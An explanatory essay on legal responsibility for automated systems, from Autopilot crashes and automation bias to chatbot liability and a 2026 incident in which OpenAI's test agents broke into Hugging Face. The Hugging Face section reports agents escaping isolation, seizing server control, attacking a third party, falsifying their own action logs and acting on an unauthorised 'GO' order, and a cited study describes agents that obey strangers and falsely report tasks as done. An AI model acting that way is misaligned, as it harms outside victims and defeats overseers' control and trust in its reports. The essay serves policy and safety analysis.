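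Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow from the jury's division of responsibility alone, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and a company responsible for a third of a crash could still have behaved very badly. The foundation also maintains that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which is a better argument if it can show this.

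The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but it may still be overturned on appeal. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla the same day and listed the appeal as pending.

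Such verdicts are also rare, because Tesla can settle. In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that the company had settled another suit before a jury could hear it. The suit concerned a 2023 crash into a parked fire engine. Like AECL's settlements over the Therac-25, this one spared the company from defending its design in public.

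### Britain names a company in advance

Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before any crash happens. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it may legally drive itself, and each authorised car must have a named company that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, prosecutors cannot charge her with speeding or dangerous driving, though she must still insure the car and make sure that children wear seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, it must give her enough time to do so, and she becomes responsible for the driving only when she takes control or that time runs out.

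The company is not prosecuted in her place if the car drives badly, but the regulator can fine it, order it to make changes or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false information about safety or withholds information, and in some cases its managers do too. An injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the company.

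The offence of withholding information addresses a real problem. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom a human driver had just knocked into its path. The car stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal regulator, later admitted filing a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Nobody was in the car to take the blame, and Cruise was held responsible far sooner than Airbus was.

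The British act would have protected neither Vasquez nor McGee. A car counts as self-driving only if nobody needs to monitor it in order to intervene immediately, and both of them were supposed to be doing that. The act therefore leaves the driver responsible in the cars where automation complacency is most dangerous. It also creates an offence of marketing such a car in a way that could lead people to think it can drive itself, which may prevent some drivers from trusting it too much.

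Having time to take over may not be enough either. A user-in-charge who has hardly driven for years could be like the pilots on Flight 447, who had a few minutes to act but did not know what to do. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts will treat someone in her position.

### Safer cars with nobody at the wheel

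Some critics would rather have a human driver who can be punished than a safer machine that can't. In 1979 Moor could only imagine computers that drove much better than people. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and in 2025 Kristofer Kusano and other researchers at the company compared its cars with human drivers. Over 56.7 million miles with no driver, the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the researchers estimated for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo later reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

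Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% reduction is uncertain, and the researchers gave a range of 39% to 99%. Suppose human drivers in some city have 100 such crashes a year. Waymo's cars would have 15 by the central estimate and 61 at the low end of the range. Even with the low estimate, anyone who insists on human drivers is accepting 39 more serious crashes a year so that there is a driver to blame for each one.

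The threat of punishment probably makes people drive carefully, but the figures for human drivers already include that benefit, and Waymo's cars still did better.

Waymo's own employees did the analysis, but outsiders can check much of it because federal rules require companies to report crashes. American driving causes about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to show much about deaths. The results apply only to Waymo's cars on the roads they use, so they aren't evidence about cars like McGee's, which a human has to supervise.

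Choosing a safer driver only partly means giving up an accountable one, because companies can be held to account for self-driving cars. California could suspend Cruise, and Britain's act will make a named company responsible for each self-driving car. A victim's family may still feel that fining a company is not the same as convicting a driver. That is a reason to hold the company to account properly, but a weak reason to keep human drivers if they would hurt more people.

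### Whom people blame

Elish's theory predicts that people blame the human operator too much. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking participants about fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control of the car. One drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Participants rated how much each was to blame. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

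So people excuse machines only when a human has also failed, as happened in Tempe and Key Largo. Friedman and Millett's computer science students had mostly been unwilling to blame the computer in 1995, so the tendency may be an old one. However, Awad's participants could also have been thinking of the manufacturer when they blamed the car. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient with makers of partly automated cars, and suggested that legislators set the standards instead. The Miami jury did put most of the responsibility on the driver, but $243 million is a substantial penalty. Jurors who hear weeks of evidence about a company's decisions may judge differently from people who read a paragraph.

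The excuse argument predicts instead that people who delegate to a machine get away with more. In 2022 Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl published a laboratory experiment in which participants delegated tasks that sometimes ended up harming someone. When harm occurred, participants avoided punishment more easily if they had delegated the task to a machine rather than a human subordinate. This result directly supports the excuse argument, but it comes from one experiment with small stakes.

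### Cheating through a machine

Wiener suspected in 1964 that people turn to machines to avoid responsibility, but admitted that he could hardly prove it. Nils Köbis and colleagues came closer to proving it in *Nature* in 2025, with 13 studies involving more than 8,000 people. In the basic task, participants reported the result of a die roll and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. Others had a program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

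| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the number personally | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule saying what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose honest or dishonest examples for the program to learn from | about half |
| Set a dial between "accuracy" and "profit" | 12–16% |

Honesty fell most when participants gave the program the vaguest instructions, whether they had chosen to delegate or had to. A participant who turned a dial towards profit could guess what the program would do, but she did not have to put the lie into words, as she would when writing a rule such as "if it is a 1, report a 6".

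The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for language models. Requests for cheating were not consistently more frequent when the agent was a machine, which counts against the idea that machines especially attract people who want an excuse. But when the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, most of the human agents refused, while the language models usually complied. Wiener had noticed that a machine never gives its owner a questioning glance, and this experiment measured how much cheating human agents prevent by refusing.

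Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A sentence in the user's own request forbidding that particular kind of cheating worked best, but a user who wants to cheat will not write one. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current agents. The finding about vague goals is more likely to last because it concerns people. It also fits common practice, since many people tell agents to raise sales or cut costs and let them choose the method.

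These studies support only part of the excuse argument. The participants were anonymous, so they had little outside blame to fear, and the machine mainly made it easier for them to cheat without feeling like cheats. A manager who has to answer for her agent's actions might choose a different setting.

### Automation bias

The operator in Tempe stopped paying attention, but a supervisor who pays attention can still fail by trusting the machine over better evidence. Psychologists call this automation bias. It includes missing a problem because the machine did not report it, and following the machine's advice when other information shows the advice is wrong.

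In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, and some had a computer that warned them of problems. The computer was usually right, but it failed to mention some events that the gauges showed plainly. Students with the computer missed 41% of these events, while students with only the gauges missed 3%. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Experiments that planted errors in medical advice showed that doctors make similar mistakes.

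A year later the same researchers tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This supports holding supervisors responsible, because a supervisor who expects to explain herself checks more carefully. If nobody ever blamed operators, there might be more crashes like the one in Tempe. But the gauges in the experiment were correct and easy to read. Holding a supervisor responsible cannot help her notice an error if, like the Therac-25's operator, she has no independent information.

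### Green's survey and the oversight that works

Many governments rely on human oversight. In 2022 Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Some require that an official have the final say, and others require that the official's involvement be meaningful.

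Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. People often cannot judge how accurate an algorithm's recommendation is, they overrule good advice as well as bad, and training or explanations do not reliably help. He concluded that the policies can do harm by legitimising flawed algorithms. An agency can defend a doubtful program by pointing to the official who checks it, and when something goes wrong, attention turns to that official and away from those who chose the program. His argument extends Elish's by adding that the promise of a human supervisor protects the technology even before anything goes wrong.

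The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a program that scores each case from 1 to 20. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported that a technical fault had caused the program to show some wrong scores. Staff had been less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even though the staff did not know about the fault. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the program alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, and that the staff's decisions reduced it to 9%.

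These were real decisions by experienced workers, which makes them better evidence than most laboratory studies. The workers also had advantages that many supervisors lack. They had heard what the caller said, which was information the program lacked, they could look up the family's records themselves, and disagreeing with the score was an ordinary part of their job. By contrast, the Michigan employees who approved wrong fraud findings had only the misleading figures that MiDAS used.

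A supervisor's independent knowledge seems to matter in general. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the people alone where they were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where it was better. As programs improve, a person who approves each decision is therefore likely to make more of them worse, unless she knows something the program does not.

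People can also use their attention more efficiently if the machine helps direct it. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system sent most breast X-rays to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The clinics found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than when two radiologists read every X-ray.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public would have to be able to review and reject the plan. Allegheny County's hotline might have enough evidence to pass. An agency without such evidence could plant known errors among its program's recommendations and count how many its staff catch. Uber could have checked its operators without planting errors, by watching the recordings it was already making of them.

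## Companies and their AI agents before the law, 2017–2026

A hotline worker can compare each case with the program's score before she acts, but nobody can check every action beforehand when an AI agent takes thousands overnight. The law therefore has to settle who is responsible for actions that no person reviewed. One early suggestion was to hold the machine itself responsible.

### Electronic persons

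On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider how to compensate people harmed by robots. Its suggestions included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial was to create, "in the long run", a legal status of electronic person for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

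A legal person need not be human or conscious. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued. If a delivery robot had this status and money of its own, a pedestrian it knocked down could sue the robot. The suggestion was therefore an attempt to answer the sanction argument by giving the machine money to lose.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed legal personhood for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do, and they found no workable model for the new status. They argued that a robot with a status like a human being's might claim human rights, while one with a status like a company's would still need people to direct and represent it.

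Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made the more practical objection in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A robot has only the money somebody gives it. If its maker gives it 10,000 euros and it causes a pedestrian injuries costing 200,000, she loses 190,000 unless she can also sue the maker. If she can, she has little need for the robot to be a legal person. Insurance could pay her just as well, as Solum had seen when he imagined a program acting as a trustee.

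The Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. Some American states have ruled it out by statute, including Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). These laws prevent a company from presenting its software as a separate person to be sued in its place, but they do not settle which human or company is liable.

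### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian case tested the same idea on a small scale. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused his claim.

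British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. The airline had to pay Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

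The phrase about a separate entity was Rivers's reading of the airline's argument, and the airline never explained why it thought it was not liable. This weakens the case as proof that companies will blame their machines, which is how people often cite it. The defence would also have been weak if a human had given the advice, because companies are normally responsible for what their employees tell customers. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a clear example of how existing law can deal with the excuse argument without a special rule about AI.

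### California rules out the autonomy defence

California's legislature passed AB 316 in 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new liability, so the plaintiff must still prove her case under some other law. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was partly at fault.

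Suppose a shop's AI agent cancels a customer's order for insulin and she falls ill. AB 316 bars the shop from arguing in its defence that the agent acted by itself. The shop can still argue that it tested the agent on thousands of orders and had no reason to expect the mistake. If a jury accepts this, she could lose a negligence claim. AB 316 therefore answers the excuse argument well but leaves most of the gap argument unanswered.

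### What a European claimant must prove

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims under national laws that require fault. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that this had influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

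A companion proposal, the new Product Liability Directive, did become law. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software. The claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. She must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Several presumptions help her, though the company can rebut them:

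- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind typically follows from it.
- If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

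Suppose an agent that controls a family's heating shuts it off during a freeze, and a pipe bursts and floods the flat. The owner cannot explain what happened inside a neural network, but she can ask the court to order the company to disclose the agent's logs. If the company withholds them, the court will presume a defect. If it discloses them but no expert can interpret them, she might show that a defect is likely by finding that the agent also shut off the heating in other homes.

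The company cannot defend itself by saying that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software or updates under the company's control. It may still be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence. Where the defence remains available, a small responsibility gap remains even though the law does not require fault.

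A larger limitation is that only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. Moffatt's lost discount would not be covered, nor would the refusal of a loan. A company could not claim either if somebody else's agents broke into its computers. With the AI Liability Directive gone, these people and companies depend on other national laws.

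### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest case so far involves that last kind of harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's platform, where people share AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent received software with a known weakness and instructions to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet.

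Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

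Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. The agents had found ways to get the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to check how they got those answers. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about this grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

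The investigators could trace several steps to particular agents, which had given themselves names on the board. One called PHASEONE10841 set up the main board on 8 July by posting a request for help. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it got one of the company's servers to disclose data. That afternoon JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the main coordinators, assigning parts of the attack to others. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, which included copying some private data into a public collection.

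Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, but some agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and left. One that had stopped over such doubts resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the post as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

These details matter less for assigning blame than they would in a human gang. JAN183411 was one run of a model, and it had stopped by early on 12 July. Nobody could usefully question it afterwards, and correcting that run would have changed nothing. But OpenAI could correct or withdraw the model, as it did when it locked the research model away.

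Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records cover slightly more than 90% of the relevant agents' activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, apparently as small tests of whether they could. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. Logs can therefore be strong evidence against the people in charge only if the agents cannot alter them.

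OpenAI also published a technical report that sets out what its own staff knew and decided. Combined with the other accounts, it gives the following sequence:

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another notes on an internal server and reached the internet | A team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server during an ExploitGym test | Staff traced an alert to the test, and the on-call team advised that it need not stop |
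| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server, which crashed | Security staff removed the access they had found and rebuilt the server; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems, until 19 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, made the connection the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July |

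### Two lawsuits

Early news coverage focused on the machines. A typical headline was *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The plaintiffs in both main lawsuits over the incident reject that emphasis.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST claims that OpenAI is "responsible for the conduct of its agents" and broke California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. LASST wants a court order against future intrusions and cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

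LASST has two difficulties that AB 316 does not remove. First, it was not the victim, and says that it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to the incident. Second, the computer access law requires that somebody acted knowingly. LASST alleges that the agents did, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or by wilful blindness. A court can deal with the allegation about employees and officers in the usual way, but to accept the one about the agents it would have to find that a machine had knowledge.

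In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and a Singapore court had to decide whether one side had known that the other was making a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program could only do what he had told it to. That approach is awkward to apply to OpenAI's agents, which chose a target that no programmer had in mind. In their written reasoning, the agents called the intrusion "arguably unauthorized", which would be damaging evidence if an employee had written it. The law has long attributed employees' knowledge to their employer, but it has no settled rule for an AI agent's knowledge.

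California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint, in which he dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers the community at large. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

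Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents involving a loss of control, but Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the press report of this figure did not identify the other incidents. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That shared challenge is a reason to regulate the other labs as well, but citing it could weaken OpenAI's defence, since a danger that the whole industry has identified is harder to call unforeseeable.

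### Negligence, many hands or a gap

The break-in looks at first like the responsibility gap that Matthias described. OpenAI says the agents took actions "that no human directed". The people who restarted the tests on 7 July could not have predicted which company the agents would attack or which flaws they would find, including several that nobody knew about.

Negligence law usually requires only that a person could have foreseen harm of the same general kind and failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. By 7 July, OpenAI had evidence that agents in the same test had communicated without permission, taken control of an internal server and used it to get outside their isolated environment. Its staff had closed the routes they knew about. They then restarted the test with a persistent model and many unsolvable tasks, but without the monitoring the company used on much of its other work.

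In its defence, OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and it had a sound reason to switch off some safeguards, since it was trying to find out what the models could do at their most dangerous. OpenAI also says that monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but this refers to the version it was using in August, which it had improved with hindsight. A court would have to ask what the July version would have caught. But staff received the warning of 27 June and decided that the test could continue, so that evidence does not depend on hindsight.

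The published evidence about the incident fits ordinary negligence better than a responsibility gap. No court has yet ruled on the incident, and evidence that OpenAI has not released could support either explanation.

The incident also presents a problem of many hands, much like the one Nissenbaum found at the maker of the Therac-25. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know of the message board or understand its significance, though a team had seen some of the activity in May and the on-call staff had learned of it in June. The company has named none of these people. Outsiders also contributed, since users of Hugging Face had left their credentials exposed, and the software of both Hugging Face and the company that supplied OpenAI's internal server had security flaws. A court could still hold OpenAI liable as a single defendant, but the number of people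 involved makes it harder to find out which decision was careless, and so whether anyone has changed how such decisions are made.

The forums that could find out what happened have been weak. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. Wijk and colleagues were independent and unpaid, but OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions they could investigate, and could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted anything important that it removed. Their remit did not include whether the safeguards had been adequate, which would be the central question in a negligence case. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked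 for the kind of access that American crash investigators have, required by law if companies will not grant it. California can at least compel answers through a court.

In a future incident, a company might watch its agents closely, stop every test at the first warning and still fail to prevent an attack of a kind nobody has seen. A victim who had to prove negligence would then probably lose. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would cover this case by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Like other forms of strict liability, such a rule would compensate the victim without making anyone blameworthy.

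### Showing whom an agent acts for

The agents that reached Hugging Face all belonged to one company, so it was clear whom to sue once OpenAI had come forward. If 1,200 agents from fifty companies had met on a public website, a victim would have needed to know which company had sent each agent and what it had told the agent to do. Several proposals are meant to let victims find this out.

Alan Chan and colleagues set out the basic tools in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An agent would carry an identifier that others could check, and somebody would keep a log of its actions. Tobin South and colleagues (2025) added a record of the delegation itself in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their scheme extends the system that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another, and it uses three digital certificates. In the case of a woman who sends an agent to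 buy a plane ticket, it would work like this:

1. One certificate establishes who she is.
2. Another identifies the agent and the company that provides it.
3. A third, which she issues, states that this agent may act for her, for example to buy one ticket to Lisbon for up to 300 euros.
4. The airline checks all three before it sells the ticket. If the agent tries to buy two, the airline can refuse.

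If the agent buys the wrong ticket anyway, the record shows whether the woman gave a bad instruction, the agent went beyond it, or the airline failed to check. That would reduce the problem of many hands, but it would also make it harder for her to blame the agent for a purchase she had authorised.

The agents on the message board invented part of such a scheme themselves. On 13 July one of them accidentally impersonated another, and some then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, though one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same author, but not that the author had any right to give orders, because no human had delegated that right. South's third certificate is meant to show that a human has done so, and an agent that insisted on seeing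 one would have ignored the message "GO".

Tomašev and colleagues discuss a further difficulty, with long chains of delegation, in their 2026 paper. If one agent hires a second, which hires a third, the person at the start may not know that the third exists. They suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. Asking a human is a sensible safeguard unless it happens so often that she approves everything. But an agent has no money of its own, so it can take on liability only if a company or an insurer agrees to pay.

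An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for these records. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes a two-week test by twenty researchers of agents that had e-mail accounts and could run code. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Several reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not.

Companies have put some of these ideas into use, mostly for payments. In September 2025 Google announced a payments protocol in which users sign digital mandates that limit what an agent may buy, and Visa and Mastercard started their own schemes for recognising shopping agents the same year. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests so that websites can verify their origin. Such measures are exceptions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in early 2026, examined 30 leading agents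 and found that most did not, by default, disclose to outsiders that they were AI. Companies may prefer not to disclose this because some websites block agents.

Requiring every agent to reveal whom it works for would also let websites record what each person reads and buys. A better scheme would let a court learn the person's name without showing it to every website.

### Insurance

The European Parliament's less famous suggestion in 2017 was insurance, which has also begun to appear on the market. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, audits them against its own standard before it arranges cover. If such audits are rigorous, the insurer becomes a kind of forum that can question a company before its agents cause a loss.

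Other insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from ordinary business policies. They have little experience from which to calculate a premium, and the losses may not be independent. Careful drivers seldom all crash on the same day, but a fault in one model may harm every business that uses it at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, and once the attack began, almost every agent on the board joined it. An insurer with many customers using the same model might be unable to pay them all, so compulsory insurance for agents would probably need a limit on cover or a public fund behind it.

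### Legal duties for the agent

All these measures make some person or company answer for what an agent does. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should also place duties on the agent itself. They worry about "AI henchmen", loyal agents willing to break the law for the people they serve. Human staff might refuse to spy on an official's rival, but AI henchmen would not, and legal immunities might protect the official from being sued afterwards.

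Under the proposal, an agent would have duties but no rights, property or standing to sue, so the proposal does not revive electronic personality. Developers would have to design the agent to refuse seriously illegal instructions, and a government might have to show that an agent was law-following before giving it important work. If the agent broke the law, the people who made or used it would face the consequences.

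A legal duty on an AI agent would give courts a standard for its conduct, even though the agent cannot be punished. LASST has to argue about whether OpenAI's staff knew of the intrusion. Under such a duty, a court could instead ask whether the agents had done what would be a crime if a person did it, and then whether OpenAI had taken proper steps to prevent it.

One serious objection to the proposal is that laws are often unclear, so an agent that refuses whenever an action might be illegal would be useless to a journalist or a defence lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues limit this problem by concentrating on serious and clear violations. The other serious objection is that some laws are unjust, and an agent that enforced them without exception would be worse than a clerk who sometimes ignores violations. This problem is harder to avoid, especially for agents that work for governments.

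The Hugging Face agents also show that such a design needs more than knowledge of the law. Some of them recognised that they were probably acting without authorisation and continued. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into computer systems during ExploitGym tests. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get. A test of whether an agent obeys the law would therefore have to cover the whole system it runs in, and a company that later removed those controls could not rely on the result.
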